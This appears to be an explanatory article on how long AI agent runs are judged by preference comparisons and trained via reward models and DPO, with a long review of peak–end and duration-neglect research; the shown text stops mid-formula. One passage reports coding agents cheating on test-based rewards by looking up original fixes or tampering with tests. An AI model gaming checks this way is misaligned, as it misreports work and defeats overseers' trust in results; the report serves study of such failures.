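# How people judge long AI agent runs, and what agents learn from those judgments

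## What is a trajectory-level preference, and how does it train an agent?

An AI agent is a system that pursues a task through a sequence of actions, such as web searches or computer commands, and sees the result of each action before choosing the next. A trajectory-level preference is a judgment about which of two complete attempts at the same task is better, made without rating individual actions. Developers use these judgments to rank and train agents. This relies on people's ability to sum up a long episode in one verdict, which research on memory gives some reason to doubt. People often rate an extended episode by its most intense moment and its ending, and give little weight to its length.

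Suppose a user uploads a table of house sales and asks an agent what drives prices. The agent opens the file and finds some missing entries. It writes a short program to clean the data, gets an error message, corrects the program and runs it again. It then fits several statistical models, draws charts and sends the user a final report on what it did and what resulted. Each action, together with what the agent observes afterwards, is one step. The full record from the instruction to the last message is the trajectory, or run. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose its next action. In current agents, the policy is usually a language model.

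Real runs are longer than this sketch. *DSArena* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a public site where users upload their own data and compare two agents' analyses of it. Runs there averaged 28.5 tool calls (requests to run a program, open a file and the like) and 12 minutes, and the written reports averaged 13 pages. Agents that research questions on the web can run much longer. *MiroThinker-1.7 & H1* (MiroMind Team, 2026) reports limits for its agents of 200 turns per attempt on most tests and 300 on the hardest searches.

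Judges see different amounts of a run. *CoArena* (Kovuru and Jannu, 2026) describes a design for agents that operate a desktop computer, in which the judge sees the task, a replay of both runs and both final results, but not which system produced which. The judge can choose one side, declare a tie, mark both unacceptable, or abstain. Other sites show only the final product. In *3D GameDev Arena* (2026), voters play two games that agents built for the same task and choose the better one. Their vote still counts for or against everything the agent did to build the game, including steps that no voter saw.

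### From a label to a trained policy

A label such as "A is better than B" contains no number, and training needs one. The usual bridge is a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that each run has a hidden score R, and that the gap between two scores fixes the probability that a judge prefers one run to the other:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(R(A) − R(B)))

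If run A has a score of 2 and run B a score of 1, the gap is 1 and the formula gives 0.73, so about 73 judges in 100 should choose A. Equal scores give 0.5, and a gap of 3 gives 0.95. Only the gap matters, so scores of 11 and 10 lead to the same prediction as 2 and 1. A formula like this, which turns the qualities of two runs into a probability of preference, is called a preference model.

To build a leaderboard, the analyst finds the set of scores, one per agent, that best fits all the votes. Sun and colleagues did this with 2,038 votes on 12 language models, all running in the same agent software. Claude Opus 5 came first, 133 rating points ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol, so a user would prefer it about 68 percent of the time.

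Training requires scores for runs that no one has judged, so developers fit a reward model, typically a language model altered to output a single number. For each labelled pair, the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the Bradley–Terry formula gives to the judge's choice. If the judge preferred A but the reward model scores A at 1 and B at 2, the probability is 0.27 and the penalty is 1.31. If the scores are swapped, the penalty falls to 0.31. The fitting procedure adjusts the reward model in small steps to lower the total penalty over thousands of pairs.

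Next, the policy attempts new tasks, the reward model scores the attempts, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes the actions in high-scoring attempts more likely. In one common algorithm, which the MiroMind Team use, the policy tries the same task several times, and the algorithm compares each attempt's score with the group's average. If four attempts score 2.0, 1.0, 0.6 and 0.4, the average is 1.0. The algorithm makes the first attempt more probable and the last two less probable, and leaves the second about the same. It uses the same comparison for every action in an attempt, so a mistake in the middle of a high-scoring attempt becomes more likely along with the good actions around it, at least until training on other attempts corrects this.

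Chi, Hsu and colleagues (2026) followed this whole path in *Interaction-as-a-Judge*. They started with 20,160 pairs of websites built by coding agents, each with a vote from the user who had requested the site. They fitted reward models to these votes, and the best one picked the user's choice in about 70 percent of newer pairs. They then used one of the reward models to train a small coding model. When a model judge, an AI system used in place of a human judge, compared the results with the untrained model's, the win rate rose by 6.7 percentage points. The users had voted on finished websites after trying them out. The reward model used in training likewise scored a recording of automated clicks through the site, without access to the steps the agent had taken to build it.

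Direct preference optimisation (DPO) drops the separate reward model and trains the policy on the pairs themselves. For each run in a pair, it divides the probability of the run's actions under the current policy by their probability under a frozen copy of the starting policy, then takes the logarithm of that ratio. It multiplies the result by a constant β, which governs how far the policy may drift from the copy, and uses the product as the run's score in the Bradley–Terry formula. If the log-ratio is 3 for the preferred run and −1 for the rejected one, the gap is 4, and with β at 0.1 the formula gives the judge's choice a probability of 0.60. Training then raises that probability by widening the gap.

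The method is simpler, but it has weaknesses. *Fusing Rewards and Preferences in Reinforcement Learning* (Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues, 2025) notes that it tends to produce policies with little variety, and that the existing theory covers only single choices and environments where an action always has the same result. The theory therefore doesn't cover multi-step runs in which a web search can return different pages on different days. *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026), which applies DPO to whole runs of tool-using agents, acknowledges that one label per pair is coarse supervision for a run of many turns.

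### The assumption that steps add up

So far, R has been a single score for the whole run. In reinforcement learning theory, each step usually gets a reward r, and R is the sum of these rewards over the run's n steps.

R = r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ

The partial return is the sum of rewards over the behaviour that the judge saw. Assuming that judges choose by partial return is attractive because a learner could then infer the value of single steps from verdicts on whole runs. The assumption also requires judges to ignore the order of events, give every step's reward equal weight, and not adjust the total for length.

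The assumption became standard through work on clips much shorter than agent runs. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots and Atari-playing agents on human comparisons. Contractors compared two clips of one to two seconds each and took three to five seconds on average to answer. The reward model assigned a value to each moment of a clip, and the sum of those values went into the Bradley–Terry formula. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that this treats the judge as "indifferent about when things happen in the trajectory segment".

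The assumption was easy to meet for such clips. A judge could watch the whole clip and answer at once, so memory mattered little. The two clips in a pair had the same number of steps, so length could not favor either one. A robot's gait also has little time to get better or worse in a second or two. Earlier researchers had asked people about whole trajectories, and Christiano and colleagues moved to clips mainly to save human time. They found that longer clips gave more information per clip but less per frame, and chose roughly the shortest length at which raters no longer spent most of their effort working out what was happening. Their results show that summed rewards work well for brief clips, but they did not test whether people judge a long episode by adding up its moments.

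An average run on DSArena lasts at least 360 times as long as one of those clips. To judge it by its partial return, a user would have to assess about 28 tool calls, many of them technical, and give them all equal weight. Suppose two five-step runs differ only in when the bad step occurs, with rewards of 1, 1, −2, 1, 1 in the first and 1, 1, 1, 1, −2 in the second. Both sum to 2, so the standard model predicts that judges will choose each run half the time. A judge who gave the last step double weight would score the runs at 3 and 0, and would choose the first 95 percent of the time.

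Length raises a similar difficulty. Thirty steps worth 0.1 each sum to 3, and ten steps worth 0.2 each sum to 2, so under the standard model the longer run should win 73 percent of comparisons. A judge who went by average step quality would favour the shorter run. Some versions of the model, including one by Khorasani and colleagues, discount later steps by a constant factor. With a factor of 0.95, the twenty-fifth step counts 29 percent as much as the first, which is the opposite of giving the ending extra weight.

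Not every method starts by treating a run's score as a sum over its parts. The reward models of Chi and colleagues give one number to a whole recording without scoring its parts. DPO's score for a run is still a sum over its actions, because it uses the logarithm of their combined probability. That probability is the product of the probabilities of each action, and the logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms.

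### Who supplies the labels

Preferences traditionally come from paid annotators. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes how companies buy comparisons of chatbot answers from specialised vendors. A small contract costs about $500,000 and might run for six weeks, with detailed written instructions and weekly deliveries. Paid annotators can also compare agents' work. In *LH-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on office tasks, annotators see two interfaces that agents built from the same design and click on the one they prefer.

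Users who vote on their own tasks know what they wanted and bear the consequences of a poor answer. They also choose when to vote and apply their own standards. In the 1,751 DSArena comparisons where users gave a reason, they most often said the winning analysis was "more complete" (61 percent), followed by "more accurate" (49 percent). Users can probably see at a glance that a report is thorough, but checking its accuracy takes work.

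Model judges are cheap enough to label runs in bulk. In *Aligning Agents via Planning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) had panels of three models score runs of up to 64 turns, paired strong runs with weaker ones, and kept only the pairs on which a second automated comparison agreed. Two people then judged a sample of 291 pairs by the same written criteria and agreed well with each other. But when Sun and colleagues gave three model judges 500 of their own pairs, which ordinary users had voted on, each judge matched the user's vote in only 66 or 67 percent of cases, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance.

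### Where automatic checks take over

Comparing whole runs is now an established way to rank agents, as in DSArena and *3D GameDev Arena*. These comparisons are used less in training, at least in published work, because a computer can check the outcome of many agent tasks. The MiroMind Team train their research agent with DPO on pairs of complete runs, but they label the run with the correct final answer as preferred instead of asking people to compare the two. They then use reinforcement learning, which also rewards correct answers, and a language model decides whether the agent's answer matches the reference.

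Repairs to existing software can be checked with tests that the repaired program must pass. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes using such tests as the reward for coding agents. Because the tests examine only the final state of the code, an agent can pass by looking up the original repair online or tampering with the tests. After the team screened out badly specified tasks and began to monitor the whole trajectory for such shortcuts, the share of tasks solved by cheating fell from 28.6 percent to 0.6 percent. Automatic tests, like human judges, can therefore miss what happens in the middle of a run, though for a different reason.

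Where tests fall short, the same team scores websites against written criteria and sends an evaluating agent through large new programs. They also use feedback from real users. They mark the agent's response to each request in a session as good, bad or neutral, and train on those marks rather than on comparisons of two runs. This gives a finer signal than one verdict on the whole session.

Reward models fitted to ordinary chat preferences do not transfer easily to agent tasks. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a published recipe for training a language model, uses such a reward model in one stage but leaves agent tasks out of that stage, because the reward model's scores did not reliably reflect whether an answer met complex requirements. Sun and colleagues propose fitting reward models to votes on complete analyses instead, possibly combined with automatic checks. Outsiders cannot easily establish how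 far the leading companies already do something similar. Lambert calls the collection of preference data one of the most opaque parts of the training process, and the mix of human and AI labels behind the latest models is not public.

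## What did the experiments on peaks, endings and duration find?

The standard preference model assumes that a judge adds up the value of every step in a run. Psychologists began testing a similar assumption about pleasure and pain in the early 1990s. If people add up the moments of an unpleasant experience, they should remember it as far worse when it lasts three times as long. Participants in the experiments mostly did not, and the most intense moment and the ending predicted their later ratings much better than the length did. They were rating how something had felt, to them or to someone else, rather than how well anyone had done a job, so applying the findings to agent runs is an extrapolation.

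### Films in short and long versions

Fredrickson and Kahneman (1993), in *Duration Neglect in Retrospective Evaluations of Affective Episodes*, showed 32 students film clips. Some were pleasant, such as penguins diving off a glacier, and some were very unpleasant, such as a medical film of an amputation. The clips had no plot, so their content stayed much the same from start to finish. Each of the 12 test clips had a long version, which averaged a little over a minute and a half, and a short version, which was roughly the first third of the long one. Every student saw half of the clips in the long version and half in the short.

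During each clip, the students gave a running rating by moving a sliding knob to show how good or bad they felt at that moment, and a computer recorded the knob's position every second. As soon as the clip ended, they gave a retrospective rating by marking a line to show how much pleasure or discomfort they had felt overall. Fredrickson and Kahneman took the peak (the most extreme rating) and the end (the average over the last ten seconds) from each running record.

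The short unpleasant clips averaged 55 out of 100 for overall discomfort and the long ones 65, although the long ones lasted about three times as long. For pleasant clips the averages were 50 and 53, a difference that could easily be chance. Two of the pleasant films were rated lower in their long versions. For example, the short film of waves breaking on a beach scored 51 and the long one 45, although the average rating viewers gave while watching stayed positive throughout. The students had noticed the extra time, and guessed that the long versions lasted about twice as long as the short ones.

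Fredrickson and Kahneman then calculated, for each student, how closely the overall ratings followed the peak, the end and the length of the clips. Peak and end together correlated with the overall rating at 0.78 for pleasant clips and 0.69 for unpleasant ones, where 1 is a perfect correlation and 0 is none. The correlations for length were only 0.13 and 0.25, and they fell to 0.06 and −0.02 when the researchers controlled for peak and end. Length had a small effect on ratings of the unpleasant clips because people felt worse the longer they watched.

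The evidence on endings is weaker. For unpleasant clips, the peak alone predicted ratings better (0.76) than the peak and end combined, and the end added almost nothing once the peak was known. Discomfort mostly rose during these clips, so the worst moment was often at or near the end, and the peak and end were strongly correlated (0.91). This overlap makes it hard to separate their effects.

Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin later acknowledged in *Back to Bentham?* (1997) that the question about overall discomfort may also have led some students to report only their strongest feeling. In Fredrickson and Kahneman's second study, a new group of 96 students watched the same clips without rating them as they watched, then ranked them to help the researchers compile a tape that would cause most viewers as little unpleasantness as possible. Length should matter a good deal in that task, but for unpleasant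 clips it correlated only 0.24 with the ranking among students who knew about the task beforehand, and 0.12 among those who learned of it afterwards and had to rely on memory.

### The rule as a formula

A person's running ratings during an episode, x₁, x₂, …, xₙ, can be combined into one overall score in several ways.

Sum = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ

Average = (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ) / n

Peak–end score = w × x_peak + (1 − w) × x_end

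Here x_peak is the most intense rating, x_end is the last one, and w is a weight between 0 and 1. Researchers usually set w at one half. The sum has the same form as the partial return in the standard preference model. Every bad moment adds to the sum, while the average and the peak–end score can stay the same however long an episode lasts.

The formulas can disagree about whether an episode has become better or worse. In a 1992 experiment that Fredrickson and Kahneman describe, Varey and Kahneman gave people lists of discomfort ratings from 0 to 10, supposedly made by another person every five minutes during an unpleasant experience, such as hearing loud drilling. People judged the series 2, 5, 8, 4 to be less unpleasant than the series 2, 5, 8, even though the longer series adds five minutes of discomfort to the same experience. The table shows what each formula gives for these two series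 and for a third with a worse ending.

| Discomfort ratings | Sum | Average | Peak–end score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 5, 8 | 15 | 5 | 8 |
| 2, 5, 8, 4 | 19 | 4.75 | 6 |
| 2, 5, 8, 6 | 21 | 5.25 | 7 |

The series 2, 5, 8, 4 is worse than 2, 5, 8 only when judged by its sum. Across all the series Varey and Kahneman used, peak and end accounted for 94 percent of the variation in people's judgments, and duration for another 3 percent. These people were reading a record of someone else's experience, which is a little closer to judging an agent run than rating their own experience would be.

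Fredrickson and Kahneman explain such results by how people remember an episode. They borrow an image from the novelist Milan Kundera, who wrote that memory makes photographs, not films. Photographs don't record how long anything lasted, so if people look back at a few of them and average the feelings these bring up, the episode's length doesn't affect the result. A person who could replay the whole episode like a film might instead add up its moments. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin describe the memory as a collage, a "representative moment" put together from several striking points in the episode.

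On this account, people may know how long something took but fail to use that knowledge because other things come to mind first. Fredrickson and Kahneman expected that drawing attention to time would reduce the neglect.

The ending might be among the snapshots simply because it is the freshest memory, but an earlier experiment by Fredrickson suggests that its meaning matters too. Participants talked with a new acquaintance in three half-hour sessions and then rated the relationship as a whole. Among those who believed the relationship was over, ratings closely followed their feelings in the last conversation. Those who expected to meet again showed no such pattern, although their last conversation was just as recent.

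### Choosing the longer pain

Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993), in *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, tested whether the same pattern would lead people to choose more pain for themselves. In one trial, 32 male students held a hand in water at 14 °C for 60 seconds, which is moderately painful. In the other, they did the same with the other hand, then kept it in the water for 30 more seconds while the experimenters gradually warmed the water to 15 °C, which is still unpleasant but less so for most people. Half the students had the long trial first. All expected a third trial, and the experimenter asked which of the first two they would like to repeat.

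Twenty-two of the 32 students chose the long trial. The choice depended on whether the ending had felt milder. Among the 21 students whose running ratings fell by at least two points as the water warmed, 17 chose the long trial. Of the other 11, who felt little or no relief, six chose the short one. The peak–end formula predicts both results. On a scale from 0 to 14, the 21 students rated their pain at 8.5 on average after 60 seconds and at 4.4 after 90. With 8.5 as the peak, the short trial scores 8.5 and the long one 6.45. For students who felt no relief, the two trials score about the same.

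Kahneman and colleagues repeated the experiment without the running ratings, to check that the ratings had not drawn attention to particular moments. Of 37 people, 24 chose the long trial. That result alone could be chance, but across both experiments 46 of 69 people, or two thirds, chose the long trial. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin report that Schreiber and Kahneman later found the same preference with noise. When choosing which sound to hear again, people preferred ten seconds of an unpleasant loud sound followed by four seconds of a quieter one to the ten loud seconds alone.

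These choices violate temporal monotonicity, the principle that adding a bad stretch to an episode cannot make the whole better. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin derive it from two simpler principles: adding a neutral stretch leaves an episode's value unchanged, and making any moment worse cannot improve the whole. Adding 30 neutral seconds to the 60-second trial would therefore leave its value unchanged, and making those seconds painful could only keep that value the same or lower it.

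They add one more principle, that improving one part of an episode improves the whole regardless of what the rest contains. They then show that overall value must be a sum over moments, although the momentary ratings may first need rescaling. The proof assumes that each momentary rating already includes everything that matters about that moment, such as the effect of what came before it. This assumption is reasonable for pain but more demanding for steps in a piece of work, where a later action can undo or complete an earlier one.

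The peak–end score breaks the principle because the new ending replaces the old one. When a mildly painful stretch follows a more painful one, the peak stays the same and the end improves, so the score improves even though the total pain has increased.

Kahneman and colleagues call the students' choice a mistake, and doubt that anyone would have kept a hand in the water if offered a towel after 60 seconds. One student remarked, when comparing the lengths of the trials, "The choice I made doesn't seem to make much sense." Most of the students remembered the long trial as causing less discomfort overall, and this memory correlated strongly with their choice (0.80). Their beliefs about which trial had lasted longer barely correlated with it (0.16). But six students thought the long trial had been the shorter one and nine noticed no difference, so nearly half the group may have chosen partly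 because they misremembered the durations, as well as because they gave duration little attention.

People's choices also seem to depend on how they compare the trials. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin mention unpublished experiments in which people chose directly between written pain profiles of a long and a short trial. Almost everyone avoided the longer pain, but most people who judged such profiles one at a time followed the peak–end rule. In the cold-water trials, the students compared two memories, and nothing showed them that the longer trial contained all of the shorter one.

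### Patients' memories of a painful procedure

In a study published in 1996, Redelmeier and Kahneman examined the question at a Toronto hospital with patients having a colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a flexible tube. In the main group, 101 patients rated their pain every minute and later rated the procedure as a whole. The procedures lasted from 4 to 69 minutes. According to Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin, the average of peak pain and pain at the end correlated with patients' overall ratings at 0.67, while duration correlated at only 0.03. Most observers would say that one patient in the study had an easier time than another, but the first patient remembered the procedure as worse because the pain was still high when it ended.

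For another 53 patients, an observer estimated the pain every minute in the patient's place. The peak and end of these estimates correlated with the patients' later ratings at 0.71. The doctors neglected duration, as their patients did. Their answers about whether a patient should have had more anaesthetic had almost no relation to how long the procedure had taken (0.05).

These were ordinary procedures, and patients with a painful ending may have differed from the others in ways that nobody recorded. Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman (2003), in *Memories of colonoscopy*, therefore ran a randomised trial with 682 patients. For half of them, the doctor left the tip of the instrument resting in the rectum for up to three minutes before removing it. This was uncomfortable but usually hurt less than what had come before. The staff opened the envelope with the patient's assignment only in the final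 stage, so the assignment could not affect how they carried out the earlier stages. The patients never knew which group they were in.

Pain in the last three minutes averaged 1.7 out of 10 with the added ending and 2.5 without it. Afterwards, patients with the added ending rated their total discomfort at 4.4 on average, against 4.9 for the others. When patients ranked the colonoscopy among eight unpleasant experiences, such as a visit to the dentist, 8 percent of those with the added ending put it last, compared with 14 percent of the others. The milder ending improved patients' memories, but half a point is a small gain given how widely the ratings varied.

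The trial provides less evidence about whether patients neglect duration, because procedures in the group with the added ending lasted only about a minute longer on average, out of 27 minutes. The added ending's effect on behaviour is also uncertain. Over the next five years or so, 53 percent of patients in that group came back for another colonoscopy, compared with 48 percent of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. It became statistically significant only after Redelmeier and colleagues adjusted for the patients' medical history, the reason for the procedure and its findings.

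### A plain average predicts ratings about as well

Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues (2022) pooled 174 effect sizes from many experiments in a meta-analysis, *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?*. They found a correlation of 0.581 (95 percent confidence interval 0.487 to 0.661) between peak–end scores and retrospective ratings, which accounts for about a third of the variation in ratings. Peak and end predicted ratings better than an episode's beginning, least intense part, or trend did. Duration had almost no effect on ratings.

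But Alaybek and colleagues also found that the simple average of all the moments predicted ratings about as well as the peak and end did. This makes it harder to tell whether people judge an experience by two moments or by a fair impression of the whole. Either process would ignore duration and produce ratings that correlate highly with the peak–end score.

The two scores are usually close because an episode's moments are not independent of each other. *Peak-End rule versus average utility* (Cojuharenco and Ryvkin, 2008) identifies two causes. First, if each moment feels much like the one before, the peak and the end will be close to the average. Second, people differ in how they perceive the same thing. Someone who finds a procedure very painful throughout will have a high peak, a high end and a high average, while someone who barely feels it will have low values for all three. In a group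 that includes both kinds of people, all three measures will predict who remembers the most pain. *If you were happy and you know it, clap your hands!* (Scharbert, Utesch and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier studies of everyday mood in which peaks correlated with the average at 0.79 to 0.84 and endings at 0.60 to 0.69.

The surprising preference for a longer bad episode does not show whether people follow the peak–end rule or average every moment, because both rules can predict it. Adding a 4 to the series 2, 5, 8, for example, lowers both the average and the peak–end score. To tell the two rules apart, an experimenter needs to add a stretch that is worse than the average but better than the peak. Adding a 6 raises the average to 5.25 but lowers the peak–end score to 7. In the colonoscopy trial, the last minutes of the longer procedure were milder than both the peak and the average, so both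 rules predict a better memory.

It is unclear from the trial's other figures whether patients' ratings followed average pain or the peak–end rule. Average pain correlated with the ratings at 0.56, compared with 0.44 for peak pain and 0.33 for final pain. An equal mix of peak and final pain would reach about 0.54 if the two were unrelated, and less if they were positively related, so the correlations favour the average. However, the added ending lowered remembered discomfort by 0.5 points, while average pain fell by only 0.2 and the peak–end score by about 0.45. That looks more like the peak–end rule, but the 0.5 figure has a margin of error of about 0.4 in either direction, so it is consistent with both.

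Some studies have compared the rules more directly. Lim, Yoon and colleagues (2020), in *Retrospective Evaluation of Sequential Events and the Influence of Preference-Dependent Working Memory*, had 66 men rate the attractiveness of women in photographs, one at a time, and later rate whole sequences of four or seven of the pictures. The average of the single ratings predicted a sequence's rating better than the peak and end did, though the peak and the end each had some predictive power. Scharbert and colleagues asked 1,889 people about their mood several times a day for four weeks, and at the end asked how happy they had been. Peaks and endings influenced the answers somewhat beyond the effect of the average, but how much depended on the wording of the question. Other experiments have found no sign of the peak-end rule.

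A judge following either rule would ignore an agent run's length, but only one following the peak–end rule would consider the order of its steps. In the earlier pair of five-step runs, the bad step, worth −2, comes third in one run and last in the other, and every other step is worth 1. Both runs average 0.4, so a judge who averages would not prefer either. If the bad step counts as the peak, the peak–end scores are −0.5 and −2, and the Bradley–Terry formula gives the first run an 82 percent chance of winning. That figure is a calculation, and it extends the rule beyond the founding experiments on films, cold water and medical procedures, in which no episode mixed pleasant and unpleasant moments.

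## When does the peak–end rule fail, and does it apply to judging performance?

There are good reasons to doubt that the peak–end rule applies to people who judge AI agents. If the rule describes how people remember their own pleasure and pain, it may not apply to judgments of work at all. An annotator comparing two runs has not endured either of them, and the task is to pick the better run, not to report how it felt to watch. The record is usually still on the screen, so the annotator can also scroll back to a forgotten step.

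Some older experiments already weaken the first two objections. Varey and Kahneman's participants read about someone else's discomfort, in lists short enough to take in at a glance, and the peak and end still predicted their judgments very well. The doctors who performed the colonoscopies felt no pain either, but they neglected duration as much as their patients did. Both groups were judging pain, however, so the objection that annotators judge quality is harder to answer. Later research has also found limits to the rule even for feelings.

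### Limits of the rule for feelings

Tully and Meyvis (2016), in *Questioning the End Effect*, reproduced results that look like an end effect but found evidence that other processes drove them. They conclude that a moment does not get extra weight just because it comes last. A mild ending to a painful procedure, for example, also lowers the average pain and makes the procedure seem to improve. To isolate the effect of position, an experimenter would have to move the same moment between the start, middle and end with everything else fixed.

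The same problem arises with agents. If an agent's last command deletes the file the user wanted, a judge will mark the run down because the file is gone, and would do the same if the agent had deleted it earlier. A low rating for a run that ends badly therefore doesn't by itself show that judges overweight endings.

The rule has also failed for small pleasures. In 2008, Do, Rupert and Wolford reported that trick-or-treating children were less satisfied with a chocolate bar followed by bubblegum than with the bar alone. Mah and Bernstein tried to reproduce this in three experiments with 988 people in total (*No peak-end rule for simple positive experiences observed in children and adults*, 2019). In the largest, 560 people aged 2 and over received a Mars bar, a lollipop, or both in either order, and rated how they felt about the gift on a seven-point scale of smiling faces.

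On average, people rated a Mars bar alone 5.72 and a lollipop alone 4.53. For a Mars bar followed by a lollipop, the peak–end rule with equal weights predicts about 5.1, as does a plain average of the two sweets. The actual average was 5.76, which counts against both. The data were about 12 times as likely if the second sweet made no difference as they were if the peak–end rule held. People seem to have judged the pair by the better sweet, although the ratings were so close to the top of the scale that a bonus for the second sweet would be hard to detect.

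The other two experiments were less decisive. Among 203 students, the Mars bar scored 6.02 alone and 5.90 with a lollipop after it. Children aged 8 to 15 rated magnetic rocks 6.04 alone and 5.50 when a wooden craft stick followed. The rule predicts a drop like this, but with only 22 or 23 children in each group, it could be chance. Across all three experiments, the evidence favoured no effect by about 8 to 1. Mah and Bernstein point out that a gift of two sweets is brief and simple and people rated it at once, so they may not have needed a mental shortcut. A judge looking at two short, clear runs may not need one either.

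Miron-Shatz (2009), in *Evaluating Multiepisode Events*, tested the rule on a longer and more varied experience, a whole day. Participants (810 in the United States, 820 in France and 805 in Denmark) divided the previous day into episodes and reported how they had felt in each. They also rated the day as a whole and said whether it had contained a wonderful or an awful moment. The best predictor of the overall rating was the average feeling across episodes, weighted by length, so an hour's commute counted four times as much as a 15-minute coffee break. The end of the day had no detectable influence. Awful moments lowered the rating beyond their effect on the average, while wonderful moments raised it only sometimes.

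In that study, extreme moments counted for more when people compared the day with other days than when they rated it on its own. This matters for agents because a trajectory-level preference is always a comparison. Miron-Shatz also cautions that a day has no single goal or theme, so the findings may not extend to events that do. An agent run has a goal, and its last step usually shows whether the agent reached it, while the end of a day is often just the time before bed.

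Good and bad feelings also leave different traces in memory. The National Study of Daily Experiences, a telephone survey of American adults, asked people on each of seven evenings how much of the time they had felt various emotions, such as cheerful or nervous. On the last evening, it also asked about the week as a whole. Among 1,812 respondents, the average of the daily reports was by far the strongest predictor of the weekly answer for both kinds of feeling, with standardised weights of 0.71 for positive feelings and 0.63 for negative ones. (A standardised weight of 0.5 means that a rise of one standard deviation in the predictor goes with a rise of half a standard deviation in the rating.)

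Beyond that average, the last day had a weight of 0.22 for positive feelings and the best day had none. For negative feelings, the worst day had a weight of 0.21 and the last day had none. People gave their last daily report and their weekly report in the same interview, so their mood that evening may have influenced both and exaggerated the effect of the last day. The asymmetry still suggests that a formula with a single "peak" is too simple for episodes with both good and bad moments. If the same asymmetry holds for agent runs, a judge would remember the agent's worst mistake better than its best step.

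The peak–end rule may also depend on how strong the feelings were and how long ago they occurred. *End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care* (2026) notes that the best-known demonstrations involved intense experiences such as labour pain, and that evidence from calmer everyday episodes is weaker. It also describes research in which peaks and endings predicted ratings soon after an event but no longer did so somewhere between three and seven weeks later. Annotators usually vote straight after seeing a run, when any peak–end effect should be strongest.

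Mild episodes can still fit the rule. In *The Peak–End Rule and Retrospective Emotional Valence in Digital Learning Tasks* (2026), people used a word-learning app and later rated how pleasant the session had been. These overall ratings correlated at 0.76 with the average of the peak and end page ratings, but at 0.31 with the average for all pages. Participants reconstructed the page ratings afterwards, so the same memories may have shaped both. An annotator's mild irritation at a clumsy agent is probably closer to this experience than to a colonoscopy, but the app's users were also reporting a feeling rather than judging performance.

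### How the question changes the answer

Ariely and Loewenstein (2000) argue in *When Does Duration Matter in Judgment and Decision Making?* that people often leave duration out of a rating because they think the questioner wants it left out. In their example, a colleague asks how your trip to the Grand Canyon was. If you had two weeks of slightly better than average days and answer "wonderful" because they added up to a lot of pleasure, you will mislead the colleague, who wants to know how good a typical day there is. People who leave duration out of a rating might still care a great deal about it when deciding what to do next.

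They tested this in four experiments with students, all using the same 27 unpleasant high-pitched sounds. The sounds lasted 10, 15 or 22.5 seconds. Some stayed at one of five loudness levels, while others got louder, quieter, or both. In one experiment, students rated how annoying each sound was overall. In another, they named the lowest payment they would accept to hear it again. In the other two, students first learned a standard sound of medium loudness and length by hearing it repeatedly. One group then rated each new sound against the standard, and the other chose which of the two to hear again. The table shows the standardised weights of the loudest moment, the final moment and the duration in students' answers.

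| Task | Peak | End | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate each sound on its own | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.12 |
| Name a price for hearing it again | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.33 |
| Rate it against the standard | 0.49 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Choose between it and the standard | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.30 |

Students gave duration little weight when they rated the sounds one at a time, but more when they compared sounds or chose between them. When they chose, which is the task most like voting on two agent runs, duration counted almost as much as the peak or the end. The end still kept most of its weight, and in all four experiments students preferred sounds that became quieter towards the finish.

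We can't tell from these figures whether people actually used the peak and end. Ariely and Loewenstein also predicted the answers from average loudness, the trend at the end, and duration. These predictions were about as accurate for ratings and slightly more accurate for choices, explaining 60 percent of the variation in choices compared with 56 percent for peak, end and duration.

They add that choosing the longer pain, as in the cold-water experiment, does not prove that people ignore duration. Someone might judge a series of discomfort ratings by adding them up and then adding the final change. The series 2, 5, 8 would score 15 + 3 = 18, and the longer series 2, 5, 8, 4 would score 19 − 4 = 15. This person would prefer the longer series despite counting every minute of it.

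Kahneman accepted that last point in Ariely, Kahneman and Loewenstein (2000), *Joint Comment on "When Does Duration Matter in Judgment and Decision Making?"*. He also agreed that people often have good reason to leave duration out of a rating, and that they consider it in decisions when it is obvious. But he doubted the experiments showed that choosing, in itself, makes people pay more attention to duration. He objected that every student had heard the same sounds at three lengths, which alone would draw attention to duration, whereas in ordinary life people evaluate events one at a time and later choose by what they remember. He cited an unpublished result from the colonoscopy patients. About a month after the procedure, 89 of them said whether they would prefer another colonoscopy or a stomach X-ray, and their answers were unrelated to how long the colonoscopy had taken (a correlation of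 0.01). Ariely and Loewenstein replied that most of the patients had received drugs, some of which distort the sense of time, and that even the peak and end explained less than 4 percent of the variation in these choices.

For agents, the answer to this dispute depends on how developers collect the votes. A paid annotator who compares many pairs of runs of different lengths is in much the same position as the students who heard the sounds. A user who votes once, on a single task, has less reason to notice length, but can still compare the two runs. In either case, extra steps in an agent run may mean wasted effort or careful work, whereas extra seconds of an unpleasant noise are plainly worse.

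What people are asked can also change how much the beginning and the end affect their judgment. In *Current Mood vs. Recalled Impacts of Current Moods after Exposures to Sequences*, people saw sequences of lottery wins and losses. A good ending raised their current mood by 0.66 points on a scale from −3 to 3, while a good beginning had almost no effect (−0.08). A control group recalled how the outcomes had affected their mood, independently of how they felt at that moment. In this group, a good beginning raised the rating by 0.37 points and a good ending by 0.24. An annotator who reports a gut reaction may therefore give more weight to the ending than one who tries to recall what each part of the run contributed.

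### How people update an opinion as evidence arrives

Judging an agent is in some ways closer to weighing evidence than to remembering pain. In 1992, the psychologists Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn published the belief-adjustment model, which describes how the order of evidence affects an opinion. It does not require the person to feel anything. The person starts with an opinion and adjusts it as each new item comes in:

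Sₖ = Sₖ₋₁ + wₖ × [s(xₖ) − R]

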